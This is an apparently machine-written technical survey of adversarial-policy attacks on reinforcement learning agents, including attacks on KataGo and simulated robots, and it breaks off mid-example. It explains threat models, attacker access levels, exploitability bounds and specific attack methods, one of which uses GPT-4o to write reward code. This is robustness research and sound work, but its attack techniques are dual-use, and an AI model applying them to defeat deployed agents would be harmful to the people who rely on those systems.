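# Attacker access assumptions in adversarial policy experiments

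## What does a threat model specify when an agent is attacked by an opponent?

A threat model states what the attacker knows, what it can do, what resources it has, and what the agent under attack may do in response. In the experiments covered here, the attacker trains an adversarial policy, which is a way of playing meant to beat one particular AI agent and need not work well against others. Researchers use adversarial policies to look for weaknesses in agents that otherwise perform well, such as simulated wrestling robots and programs that play the board game Go. Some attackers can only play games against the agent and watch the results, while others can run its neural network on positions they choose or practise against older, weaker versions of it.

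### Victims and adversaries

A policy is a rule, usually a neural network in current systems, that turns an agent's observations into actions or probabilities over actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. In a game, the reward may be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In self-play, an agent trains against current or older copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Most games in this field have two players and are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses.

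Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Policies*, set up the attack that the later Go experiments took over. The victim, a trained agent, sits in one seat. The attacker, a person or a group, controls the other seat and trains an agent for it, the adversary. In their notation the game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a reward for each player, and a transition function T that gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and both players' actions. The victim's policy π stays frozen while the adversary trains. From the adversary's seat the victim is then simply part of the environment:

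T_adv(s, a) = T(s, a, a_victim), where a_victim is drawn from π(s)

The two-player game is now a single-player problem, so the attacker can use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Even an attacker who knows the rules of the game has to learn by playing, because T_adv contains the victim's policy, which the attacker cannot read.

Much of the research on attacking reinforcement learning agents lets the attacker edit what the agent sees. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the true state s, and the target policy acts on s + δ. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) also perturbs a robot controller's observations, changing each coordinate by at most ε. An adversary that plays as an opponent, by contrast, can only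 make legal moves, and the victim sees those moves accurately. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian, who can step in front of a self-driving car's camera but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

The distinction between altering an agent's input and playing against it also matters in Go. Lan and colleagues showed in 2022 that KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays badly at low search settings after an attacker adds two chosen moves to the board. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, object that the altered move history implies that KataGo itself chose a poor move one turn earlier. They also note that an attacker who could force moves on an opponent could win more easily by forcing it to resign. For input attacks, ε measures the attacker's strength. An opponent that only plays legal moves has no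 equivalent parameter, so the threat model has to specify its strength through the information, games and computing time available to it.

### Tree search and KataGo

Strong Go programs do not just play the move that their network rates highest. They run Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. The network supplies two things for each position: a probability for every legal move (the policy head) and an estimate of the chance of winning (the value head). Each pass through the tree, or playout, starts from the current board and walks downwards, choosing at every step the move c with the highest score

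V(c) + k · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average value found so far below c, P(c) is the network's probability for c, N(c) is the number of playouts that have gone through c, N is the total number of playouts over all the alternatives, and k is a constant (1.1 in KataGo's original version). V(c) steers the search towards moves that have turned out well, and the other term steers it towards moves that the network rates highly but few playouts have explored. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds it, evaluates it and updates the averages. After a set number of playouts, the program picks a move, strongly favouring the one with the most playouts. The number of positions it examines before each move is its visit count. A program at one visit does no search and plays directly from the policy head.

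KataGo is the victim in the best-documented experiments. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how it learned from random play, with no human games, over 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors (GPUs). It played 4.2 million games against itself and surpassed ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that had needed about 2,000 GPUs for two weeks. Wu published the code and the trained networks. Volunteers have since trained KataGo much further, and Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they attacked took at least 15,881 GPU-days to train. They also estimate that it plays like a weak professional with no search and better than any human at more than about 128 playouts a move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the superhuman threshold at 64 visits. Both figures are modest, since a single consumer machine can run thousands.

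### Exploitability, and why every attack gives a lower bound

Game theory has an exact measure of how beatable a policy is. Let v(π, α) be the average score of a victim playing π against an opponent playing α. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, set out the standard definitions, which for one seat come to this:

- the best response to π is the opponent that holds it to the lowest score: b(π) = argmin_α v(π, α)
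- the value of the game is the score that the best possible player can guarantee: v* = max_π min_α v(π, α)
- the exploitability of π is the gap between them: e(π) = v* − v(π, b(π))

An attacker never finds b(π) in a game the size of Go, because that would require searching the whole game tree. The attacker instead has a trained adversary α. Since b(π) is by definition the opponent that holds the victim to its lowest score, v(π, α) ≥ v(π, b(π)), and therefore v* − v(π, α) ≤ e(π). An attack thus gives a lower bound on the exploitability e(π), apart from the sampling error in a win rate measured over a finite number of matches.

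The value v* is often unknown, but it isn't needed if the victim plays each seat equally often, because the two players' values cancel in a zero-sum game. In Go, with a win scored 1, a loss scored 0 and the colours split evenly, the average value is one half. An adversary that wins 90 percent of these games shows that the victim's exploitability is at least 0.4.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to calculate a victim's exploitability exactly. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the value of the game is 0. Suppose the victim plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, gaining 0.25 per game on average. Always playing rock wins and loses a quarter each, averaging 0, and always playing scissors loses 0.25 per game. No mixture of moves can do better than the best single move in it, so paper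 is a best response and the victim's exploitability is 0.25. An attacker whose training stalled at half rock and half paper would measure 0.125, which is a correct lower bound but only half the true value. An attacker who tried only rock would measure 0 and might wrongly conclude that the victim can't be exploited.

Access matters even in this toy case. An attacker who can run the victim's policy can read the three probabilities immediately, while one who can only play against it must estimate them from results. The payoff from a single game of always playing paper has a standard deviation of about 0.83, so it takes roughly 44 games before an average gain of 0.25 is two standard errors above zero.

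Researchers can check how loose the bound is in practice only where they know the right answer. Timbers and colleagues used search and reinforcement learning to train adversaries against very simple players in a simplified form of two-player poker. Against a player that moves at random, their adversary recovered 99 percent of the true exploitability, while an older method with hand-written poker knowledge recovered 65 percent. Against a player that always calls, the trained adversary recovered 69 percent and the older method 99 percent. Both victims play about as badly as a poker player can, yet each method missed about a third of the exploitability of one of them.

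Exploitability alone can also give the same score to agents that differ greatly in robustness. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They suggest also considering how much training it takes to find the exploit. Tseng and colleagues formalize this by defining a victim's training-compute robustness at a given win rate as the least computation needed to train an adversary that reaches that win rate without using more computation per move than the victim. An experiment can only give an upper bound, since an attack that takes less computation to train may always exist.

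Limiting an attacker's computing power makes more sense in Go than in image classification. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, argues against artificial limits because a defence that stretches an attack from one second to ten has not made the classifier more robust. That is surely right for such a small increase. But perfect play in Go is out of reach, so every practical Go program loses to some opponent. Without a limit on computing power, every such program fails the test equally, and most of what is left to measure is how much computation an attack needs.

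### The choices a threat model fixes

The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) requires a threat model to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. When the attacker is an opponent in a game, its goal is to win, but who wins can depend on how the game is scored. In one Go experiment by Timbers and colleagues, the adversary won because the software scored the game without removing dead stones. Human players would have removed them, and the victim would have won. Besides the goal, an experiment with an adversarial policy must specify at least five things.

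- What the attacker knows about the victim. With white-box access the attacker can read its weights or internal activations. With gray-box access the attacker can run its network on any input but cannot read the weights or take gradients through them. With black-box access the attacker can play against it and see the results.
- How many queries to the network the attacker may make, and when. The adversaries of Wang and colleagues run the victim's network during training and again while choosing each move in a match, so their attacker needs that access at both stages.
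- How many games the attacker may play against the victim, including the large number that an untrained adversary will lose.
- Whether the attacker controls the victim's settings and can get older versions. KataGo's entire training history is public. Wang and colleagues started one adversary against an early version with no search, moved to a harder one each time its win rate passed a threshold, and ended 28 stages later against the strongest version at 131,072 visits.
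- Whether the victim may change. Gleave and colleagues assume that it does not, on the grounds that developers of safety-critical systems validate a model and then freeze it. Other experiments let the victim's developers retrain it against a known attack.

Threat models take their names from the attacker's access to the victim's network. Control over the victim's settings and versions gets less attention, but it can determine whether an attack gets started. An adversary that begins with random weights loses almost every game to the finished program and learns very little from those losses. Playing against weak early versions gives it games it can win.

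Labels such as "black-box" don't reliably specify what an attacker can access, so two papers can both report successful black-box attacks under quite different assumptions. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* criticized researchers for using one label for several slightly different conditions, and the practice continues in reinforcement learning. For Gleave and colleagues, a black-box attacker has unlimited access to actions sampled from the victim's policy. The attacker in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) knows nothing about the victim's architecture or parameters but sees the victim's observations as well as its own. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, the black-box attacker gets no information from the target and trains a substitute policy in the same environment. According to *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative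 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier black-box attacks on teams of agents assumed access to at least pairs of observations and actions.

### How results carry over between access levels

Let Π(A, B) be the set of adversaries that an attacker with access A and budget B could end up training, and let w(A, B) be the best win rate in that set. Suppose A′ permits everything that A permits, and B′ is at least as large as B. An attacker with extra powers can always leave them unused, so Π(A, B) lies inside Π(A′, B′), and

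w(A, B) ≤ w(A′, B′) ≤ the win rate of the best response

A win under weak access therefore also counts under stronger access. If someone can beat a program using only games played against it, they can still beat it when they also have its weights. A failure under weak access does not show that the victim is robust, because an adversary that beats it may take stronger access to find. Nor does a win under strong access show that a weaker attacker could have found the exploit. Once the adversary exists, however, others can copy its moves without the access needed to find it. A Go expert on Wang's team learned the attack on KataGo from game records and won with it unaided.

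Some pairs of access levels cannot be ranked this way. For example, an attacker with a million games and no queries can do things that an attacker with a million queries and ten games cannot, and vice versa.

The ranking also explains why defenders and attackers prefer opposite conditions. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives the usual reason for testing defences under white-box access, which is that it allows the strongest attacks and so the most accurate estimate of robustness. Someone demonstrating an attack prefers the weakest access, because a win is then more alarming. Some white-box wins are almost uninformative, since, as Tseng and colleagues observe, an attacker who can copy the victim's weights can win half its games without any training.

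All of this concerns the best adversary in each set, but a training run may not find it, and the search can fail for reasons unrelated to the victim. Timbers and colleagues attacked their own chess program at several stages of its training. They beat the version from 50,000 training steps but failed against every version from 100,000 steps onwards. They attribute this to the adversary never stumbling on a first win, which left it nothing to learn from. Stronger opponents existed that the attack did not find, since the program with search beat the standard engine Stockfish at its fifth difficulty level but at no higher level.

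Tseng and colleagues ran into the same problem in Go, where they trained a victim and an adversary in turn over nine rounds. The adversaries from three of the later rounds did poorly against the victims they had trained on, but the last adversary beat every victim, including those three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three adversaries got stuck in local minima, meaning strategies that no small change improves, and that their victims were no more robust than the rest.

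Extra access can fail to help in a given run, or even appear to hurt. Timbers and colleagues describe a poker case in which an attack that could fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in did worse in several settings than one that could only fold or call, although the larger attack had every option of the smaller one. Wang and colleagues found no gain from a more accurate simulation of the victim, which needed much more compute, in the range where they had enough compute to test it against their strongest adversary. When two experiments differ in access and also in algorithm, starting point and compute, the gap between their win rates cannot be attributed to access alone.

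### Telling an exploit from stronger play

A new program that beats KataGo might be an attack, or it might just be a better Go program. Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call a better program an attack, even if training it took a fraction of the compute used to train KataGo. They report the compute the adversary uses for training and inference along with its win rate, which rules out simply training KataGo for longer as an attack. They also look for non-transitivity, meaning that the adversary beats KataGo but loses to players that KataGo beats.

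A ranking is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this, and so does the Go attack. The adversary beats KataGo at superhuman settings in more than 97 percent of games, KataGo beats any amateur, and amateurs beat the adversary, including a Go novice on the research team. The adversary also played over 2,300 games in a month on a public Go server and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. A player that weak must be beating KataGo by exploiting something particular to it, not by playing better Go in general. This evidence is weaker because the adversary was still simulating KataGo as its opponent in the games against humans. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of a human would have changed much, but they did not test it.

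Gleave and colleagues had found a similar cycle among simulated robots. In one of their games, a runner tries to get past a blocker, and they made a "blind" runner that could not see the blocker's position. The blind runner did worse than the sighted one against an ordinary blocker, which won 78 percent of games against the blind runner and 47 percent against the sighted one. But the blind runner did better against the adversarial blocker, winning 99 percent of games, while the sighted runner lost 86 percent.

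Non-transitivity is good evidence of an exploit, but an exploit can exist without it. The Go expert who copied the attack is also a strong player, but the expert's wins still came from the same flaw in KataGo.

It was also a surprise, because Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that real games such as Go become more transitive as players improve, which would leave little room near the top for cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Wang and colleagues estimate the 128-playout threshold for superhuman play by combining Elo ratings, which predict the result between two players from their records against others, and they state that the calculation assumes transitivity. That assumption is probably safe among programs and professionals who all try to play good Go. "Superhuman" here therefore describes KataGo's results against ordinary opponents, and an adversarial policy is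 by construction not one of them.

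## What can an attacker learn by only playing against a frozen victim?

An attacker who can only play against the victim cannot see inside its network, so they have to find a weakness by trying actions until some of them win. Ordinary reinforcement learning can do this as long as the victim stays frozen, as Gleave and colleagues showed in 2019 with simulated robots as victims. Later researchers extended the method and also called their attacks "black-box", but their attackers differ in what they can see and control.

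### How ordinary reinforcement learning trains the adversary

Take a wrestling match between two simulated robots. The attacker loads the victim's finished network into one robot and an untrained network into the other, then repeats a loop:

1. The simulator sends each robot its observations. The victim's network converts its observations into torques for the joints, and the adversary's network does the same with its own.
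2. The simulator applies both sets of torques, moves the bodies forward by one timestep and sends out new observations.
3. When the match ends, the adversary receives a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a tie.
4. After a batch of timesteps, the learning algorithm adjusts the adversary's weights so that actions which did better than expected become more likely. The victim's weights stay as they were.

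The victim is frozen, so its reactions are part of the simulated world, like gravity and friction, and the algorithm trains the adversary as it would train a single agent.

The victim's action affects the reward as well as the next state. If R(s, a, a_victim, s′) is the adversary's reward in the two-player game, its reward in the single-player problem is

R_adv(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, a_victim, s′), where a_victim is drawn from π(s)

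The attacker looks for the policy that maximizes the expected sum of γ^t · R_adv over the timesteps t. The discount factor γ, 0.99 in these experiments, makes later rewards count for less.

If the victim also learned, the same action in the same position would lead to different results early and late in training, and the adversary would be relying on outdated estimates. The formula also treats the victim as having no memory, but in three of the four games the victim is a recurrent network (an LSTM), whose next action depends on what it has seen earlier in the match. The reduction still works if the victim's memory counts as part of the environment's state, but the adversary can't observe that part.

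Gleave and colleagues used a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Alongside the adversary's policy, PPO trains a value function, a network that predicts how much reward the adversary will collect from a given state onwards. Comparing the prediction with what actually followed gives each action an advantage A, which is positive if the action turned out better than expected. Let r be the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO then maximizes the average of

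min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is 0.2 here. Making a good action more than 20 percent likelier in a single update earns nothing extra, so one lucky batch of matches can't overturn the whole policy.

### Robots that win by falling over

The games come from Bansal and colleagues (2018) and run in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In You Shall Not Pass, the runner-and-blocker game mentioned earlier, the runner wins by reaching a finish line. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout between a kicker and a goalkeeper. In Sumo Humans, two humanoid robots wrestle in a round arena, and a robot wins by staying on its feet after the other falls. Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots. Each robot senses the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints.

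Bansal and colleagues had published 11 suitable victims across the four games. They had trained them in pairs by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million timesteps, with each victim playing randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million timesteps, 1.5 to 3 percent as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. These figures exclude tuning, which included a random search over 100 settings of the algorithm in two of the games. For each victim, they trained five adversaries from different random starting weights, kept the best one and measured its win rate over 1,000 games.

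The clearest result is in You Shall Not Pass, where the adversarial blocker won 86 percent of games, compared with 47 percent for the ordinary blocker. The adversarial blocker never stands up. Instead, it drops to the ground in a contorted posture, and the runner falls over without touching it. The adversarial goalkeepers in Kick and Defend don't stand up either, and against the median victim, the adversary did better than the best ordinary goalkeeper.

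Lying down loses immediately in Sumo Humans, so the adversary learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62 and 45 percent of games against the other two victims, less than the best ordinary opponents did. A scoring change helped the adversary a little. Bansal and colleagues had counted a match as a tie if a robot fell before its opponent touched it, but Gleave and colleagues counted it as a loss for the fallen robot so that attacks without contact could win. The attack did poorly in Sumo Ants.

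To test whether adversaries win only because victims fail against anything unfamiliar, Gleave and colleagues ran the victims against a robot that moves at random and one that applies no force. Both robots won less than 1 percent of games in You Shall Not Pass and the two sumo games, so unfamiliar behavior alone doesn't make those victims lose. In Kick and Defend, however, they won as many as 30 to 50 percent, presumably because the kicker often misses on its own. An adversary's win rate in that game is therefore hard to interpret without this baseline.

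The random robot's results suggest that an untrained adversary, which plays more or less at random, wins fewer than one game in a hundred in You Shall Not Pass. PPO still found a winning strategy from there, whereas Timbers and colleagues' adversary for chess apparently never found a first win.

### The victim that cannot see its opponent

The blocker's posture could work by getting in the runner's way or by confusing it. Gleave and colleagues tested which by "masking" the runner. They replaced the opponent's position in the runner's input with a constant typical of the start of a game, and left the adversary unchanged. A blocker that wins by obstruction should do at least as well against a runner that can't see it. But the masked runner, which is the "blind" runner described earlier, almost always beat the adversarial blocker, so the posture works by confusing a runner that can see it. The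 other games showed a similar but less clear pattern.

The test shows how this particular adversary wins, but not that a masked runner is safe, because nobody trained an adversary against one. Physical attacks were also possible. After Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against the first adversary, a new adversary beat the runner by lying on the ground and tripping it.

The researchers also recorded the activations of each victim's policy network during 20,000 timesteps of play against an ordinary opponent, and fitted a statistical model (a mixture of 20 Gaussians) to them. Under this model, the activations caused by the adversary were the least likely of all. But those caused by the random robot were only slightly more likely, and the random robot hardly ever wins outside Kick and Defend, so unusual activations are at most part of the reason the attack works. The attack didn't need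 the activations, and the researchers read them only to find out why it worked.

Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim becomes more vulnerable as the adversary controls more of what it observes. The opponent's joint positions make up 24 numbers of the victim's observation in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants, where the attack is much weaker. This comparison supports the hypothesis only weakly, because the four-legged robots in Sumo Ants are also harder to topple.

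### What "black-box" includes

Gleave and colleagues grant the attacker unlimited access to the victim's sampled actions. Read literally, this would let the attacker run the victim on positions of its own choosing, which is gray-box access. Their adversary never did so, and learned only from its own observations and the results of its games. But it played those games against a private copy of the victim that was always available, in a simulator that ran eight matches in parallel and restarted each one as soon as it ended. The victims' weights were public, but Gleave and colleagues did not let the adversary use them.

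Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, object that most attacks rely on a "relaxed" black-box assumption, under which the attacker knows the victim's training rewards or its value function. Developers need both to train a policy, but a deployed robot runs on the policy network alone. The training reward often contains terms that an outsider would struggle to reconstruct, such as penalties for large torques. The value function is even more useful to an attacker because it predicts how well the victim will do from any state. An adversary could use it to steer towards states with low predictions without waiting to see who wins.

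Zheng and colleagues explicitly exempt Gleave and colleagues from this criticism. They mainly criticize SA-RL, an attack by Zhang and colleagues that perturbs a single robot's observations and needs the victim's training reward. They also object to an attack on two-player games by Gong and colleagues that needs the value function.

Their own method is called IMAP, for Intrinsically Motivated Adversarial Policy. It replaces the training reward with an indicator that is 1 if the victim succeeds (by running far enough, reaching its target or winning the game) and 0 if it fails, and the adversary tries to minimize it. Such a signal is rare and uninformative, so IMAP adds a bonus for exploring. Zheng and colleagues designed four versions:

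- state coverage, which rewards the adversary for spreading its current games over as many different states as possible
- policy coverage, which rewards it for reaching states unlike any in its earlier games
- risk, which rewards it for luring the victim towards a chosen state, such as the victim's starting position
- divergence, which rewards it for acting differently from its own past policies

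The coverage bonuses increase with a state's distance from its nearest neighbours among the recorded states. An adversary that keeps seeking new states won't win many games, so the attack weights the bonus by τ = 1/(1 + λ), where λ starts at 0 and rises whenever the adversary's win rate drops from one update to the next.

With the policy-coverage bonus and this adjustment, IMAP won 83.91 percent of games in You Shall Not Pass, compared with 59.64 percent when Zheng and colleagues ran Gleave's method. In Kick and Defend, IMAP won 56.96 percent, compared with 47.02 percent for Gleave's method. That gain looks small given that a motionless goalkeeper can win 30 to 50 percent of games.

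These results don't show how much worse an attacker does without the victim's training reward. In the two-player games, Gleave's adversary already learned from wins and losses alone, so there was no reward access to remove. In the single-robot tasks, Zheng and colleagues gave SA-RL the same success indicator as IMAP. This makes the comparison of the two algorithms fair, but measuring the effect of losing the reward would also require running SA-RL with its original reward. The closest evidence is from You Shall Not Pass, where Gong and colleagues reported 76 percent, lower than IMAP's result even though their attacker had the value function. The two attacks use different algorithms, so this only shows that an attacker can do well without the value function.

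IMAP's attacker sees the full state of both robots at every timestep. Its novelty bonus has two parts, one for the adversary's state with weight 1 − ξ and one for the victim's state with weight ξ. The attack works well with ξ at 0.5 or 1. With ξ at 0, which removes the victim's part, the win rate falls to about 60 percent, the level of the plain attack. According to the formula, then, the whole improvement depends on watching the victim's body move into new states. The paper's commentary instead attributes the improvement to the adversary's own states, so either the formula or the commentary must be wrong. If the formula is right, a stricter rule about rewards did little to make the attacker more realistic, because the attack depends on a detailed view of the victim that an opponent outside a simulator may not have.

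### An attack guided by a language model

The ARCS attack, from *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (July 2025), addresses the same lack of feedback by having a language model write the adversary's reward function. With a discount factor of 0.99, a win 500 timesteps away is discounted to less than 1 percent of its value, so intermediate rewards can speed up learning considerably. In each of four rounds, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes four candidate reward functions in code. The attacker briefly trains an adversary with each, and GPT-4o uses the training statistics to pick the best one as the starting point for the next round.

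The reward for Sumo Humans combines a score for standing upright with a fighting score for closing in on the opponent and tilting it. The fighting score is weighted by 0.3 plus 0.7 times the current win rate, so the adversary first learns to stand and then to attack.

Under the threat model, the attacker sees both sides' observations but not the victim's internals, and it cannot modify the victim's actions. The method goes beyond these limits. The prompt to GPT-4o allows the reward code to call the victim's policy on an altered state, to measure how sensitive its actions are. This would query the victim's network, although none of the three reward functions printed in the paper does so. All three do subtract a fraction of the victim's own reward. If that reward is a pure win-or-loss signal, this adds no information, but if it includes training terms, it gives the attacker information that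 Zheng and colleagues rule out.

The method also has a stage that finds "critical states", the moments when a mistake by the victim harms it most. To find them, the attacker trains a selector that replaces the victim's actions with random ones at 20 to 40 points in a match and learns which replacements do the most harm. An opponent in an ordinary match can't replace the victim's actions. In You Shall Not Pass, random actions at the selected moments raised the victim's failure rate from 52 to 79 percent, compared with 57 percent for the same number of random actions at arbitrary moments. The adversary then gets extra reward at the selected moments for changing the victim's actions a lot while changing its observations only a little. This reward is calculated using a model trained to imitate the victim.

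The attack of Gleave and colleagues, which uses a plain win-or-loss reward, won 37 percent of the time in Sumo Humans, 51 percent in You Shall Not Pass and 68 percent in Kick and Defend. With the reward from GPT-4o, the adversary won 60, 80 and 87 percent. Adding the critical states, which involves overriding the victim's actions, raised these rates to 65, 85 and 91 percent. The pattern was the same in three driving scenarios, where a hostile car tries to disrupt another car's merge, exit or lane position. Across all six environments, the new reward added 19 to 29 percentage points and the critical states added 3 to 7. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on overriding the victim's actions, although the adversary had both sides' observations throughout.

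### An attack by a bystander

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (October 2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the attacker much less access. They criticize another hidden assumption, that the adversary and the victim share a complete view of the environment at every step. This is natural for two robots in a small arena but not on a road or a large battlefield. Their attacker controls neutral agents rather than an opponent. These agents share the victims' environment but have no direct part in the victims' task.

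In Peng and colleagues' StarCraft II experiments, the victims fight an army run by the game's built-in program. Neutral units wander at random while the victims train. The team then freezes the victims and trains the neutral units to make the victims lose, though these units cannot damage them directly. These adversaries see only their own partial observations. They have no access to the victims' observations, actions, rewards or networks, and learn the victims' results and status only when the game is over.

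An adversary rewarded only at the end of a game struggles to tell which of its actions mattered. Peng and colleagues therefore train a second network, an LSTM, to divide the final result among the steps of the game. At each step, the LSTM takes the adversaries' observations as input and outputs an estimated reward, which the adversaries learn from. The LSTM is trained to minimize the squared difference between the sum of these rewards and the actual result, which is zero if the victims completed their task and a large positive number if they failed. Over many games, the steps that tend to come before a failure should get higher rewards.

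The attack still worked well. With one marine on each side, it cut the victim's win rate from 100 to 4 percent. The win rate fell from 95 to 8 percent for a victim team of eight marines and from 96 percent to zero for a mixed army of ten units. In a highway simulation with three victim cars and three adversarial ones, the victims' success rate fell from 100 to 12 percent. At an intersection with one victim car and three adversarial ones, it fell from 72 to 28 percent.

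Peng and colleagues also tested a reward calculated by rule from the complete game state at every step. The estimated reward did better on the eight-marine map and the highway, and about as well in the harder battles. The extra information did not produce a stronger attack here, probably because the estimated reward was easier to learn from.

All the attacks in the table train against the actual frozen victim in a simulator, with as many restarts as the training needs.

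| Attack | What the adversary sees during a game | Source of its reward | Further access in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | Its own body and the positions of the victim's joints | Win or loss | None |
| Zheng and colleagues, two-player games | The full state of both robots | Win or loss, plus a bonus for exploring | None |
| *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* | Both sides' observations | Code from a language model, including the victim's reward | Reward code may run the victim's network; one stage overrides its actions; an imitation of the victim |
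| Peng and colleagues | Its own partial view | An estimate fitted to the final result | The result and status of all victim agents after each game |

### What a win shows and what a failure leaves open

A win by play alone shows that the victim has a weakness that an attacker can exploit without access to its internals, and that the victim's own training may have missed. The runner in You Shall Not Pass had trained against blockers for hundreds of millions of timesteps, yet a blocker with far less training found a much better strategy. This proves that the runner and its training partner had not reached a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. Gleave and colleagues expect the attack to work even where self-play has reached a local equilibrium, in which small changes no longer help either player, because their adversary starts from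 random weights, probably far from any opponent the victim has adapted to.

Beating a frozen victim doesn't establish whether the victim has a strange blind spot or is simply the weaker player. Gleave's blocker lies on the ground and beats only a runner that can see it, so it is hard to call it good at blocking. IMAP's blocker intercepts the runner, and GPT-4o's reward functions explicitly reward the adversary for standing and fighting, so those adversaries may partly be better players. Testing them against a masked victim, which can't see its opponent, would help distinguish the two explanations.

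Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum games because in a cooperative activity such as driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable. Three cars working together can probably make a perfect driver late, and perhaps even cause a crash. The drop from 100 to 12 percent on the highway shows that neutral cars can make the victims fail, but some of that drop might remain no matter how robust the victims were.

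An attacker learns much less from a failed attack than from a successful one, because it can't tell whether the victim is robust or the search was poor. Zheng and colleagues attacked a walking robot by slightly perturbing its observations. The robot scored 0.95 when undisturbed. SA-RL lowered the score only to 0.85 after 5 million timesteps, while IMAP with its risk bonus lowered it to −0.04 within half a million, with the same access to the same victim. The attacker also couldn't have known in advance which bonus to use. Among victims hardened in the same way, the risk bonus did the most damage to a four-legged robot, and the policy coverage bonus did the most to a two-legged one. Zheng and colleagues recommend trying all four bonuses.

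The original attack has produced very different results in different experiments. Gleave and colleagues' best adversary won 86 percent of games in You Shall Not Pass. In the same game, the method won about 60 percent when Zheng and colleagues ran it and 51 percent in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*. Training budgets, random starting weights and the choice of the best of five runs could all contribute to the gap. From the 51 percent result alone, a trained adversary would seem only slightly better than the ordinary blocker, which wins 47 percent.

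## What changes when the attacker can query the victim's network?

An attacker who can query the victim's network can try a move on a private board, look up the victim's likely reply, undo both and try something else. Without that access, the attacker has to reach a position in a game to learn how the victim responds to it, and can't take moves back. Query access therefore lets the adversary use tree search, with the victim's network choosing the opponent's moves. Wang and colleagues beat KataGo with this kind of search, and Timbers and colleagues used a similar one against a private Go program.

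### The threat model for KataGo

Wang and colleagues give their attacker gray-box access to a frozen KataGo, so it can query the network but not read the weights. They say anyone who can run a copy of a program has this access, whether the program is open-source or commercial.

KataGo's weights are public, so a real attacker would have more than query access. The team barred the adversary from using the weights, which ruled out the trivial attack of copying the victim. For a closed commercial program, query access may be too strong an assumption, because a buyer can play against the program but may see only the moves it chooses, not the probabilities behind them.

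The team expected KataGo's weaknesses to be hard to find, because self-play should already have exposed the easy ones and trained them away.

### Training on games against the victim

When KataGo trains on games against itself, its policy head learns to imitate the moves that the tree search settled on, and its value head learns to predict who won. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary the same way, but on games against a frozen KataGo, a method they call victim-play. They trained it only on positions where it was the adversary's turn to move. Including KataGo's turns would have partly trained the adversary's policy head to imitate the program it was meant to exploit.

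The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, while the strongest KataGo network of the time had 40 and needed about 48 times as much arithmetic per evaluation. The team started the adversary from random weights, partly because this encourages it to explore for weaknesses instead of just becoming a better Go player.

KataGo's training method includes extra prediction tasks, such as predicting which player will own each point on the board at the end of the game. These tasks let the random network learn even from the games it loses.

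### A search that samples the victim's replies

Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search treats the opponent as a copy of the searching player. On the opponent's turns, the search follows the reply that looks worst for the searching player, according to that player's own network. This makes sense in self-play, where the opponent is a copy, but it mispredicts the moves of a different opponent.

Wang and colleagues therefore use two rules for walking down the tree. They call the method Adversarial MCTS, and its basic version A-MCTS-S, where the S stands for "sample":

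- If the adversary is to move, go to the move c with the highest V(c) + k · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c)).
- If the victim is to move, query the victim's network on the position and draw the reply at random from its policy head.

The formula is KataGo's, but P(c) and the position values used to compute V(c) come from the adversary's network. The averages and counts also leave out positions where the victim is to move, unless the game has ended there. The paper doesn't explain this, but it is probably because the adversary's network trains only on its own turns and so hasn't been trained to evaluate the victim's.

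A made-up example shows one walk. Suppose the adversary is choosing between moves A and B, and k is 1.1. Earlier walks have given A an average value of 0.20 over 6 positions and B an average of 0.15 over 3. The adversary's policy head gives A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.4. N is 9, so the scores are

A: 0.20 + 1.1 · 0.5 · 3/7 ≈ 0.44

B: 0.15 + 1.1 · 0.4 · 3/4 = 0.48

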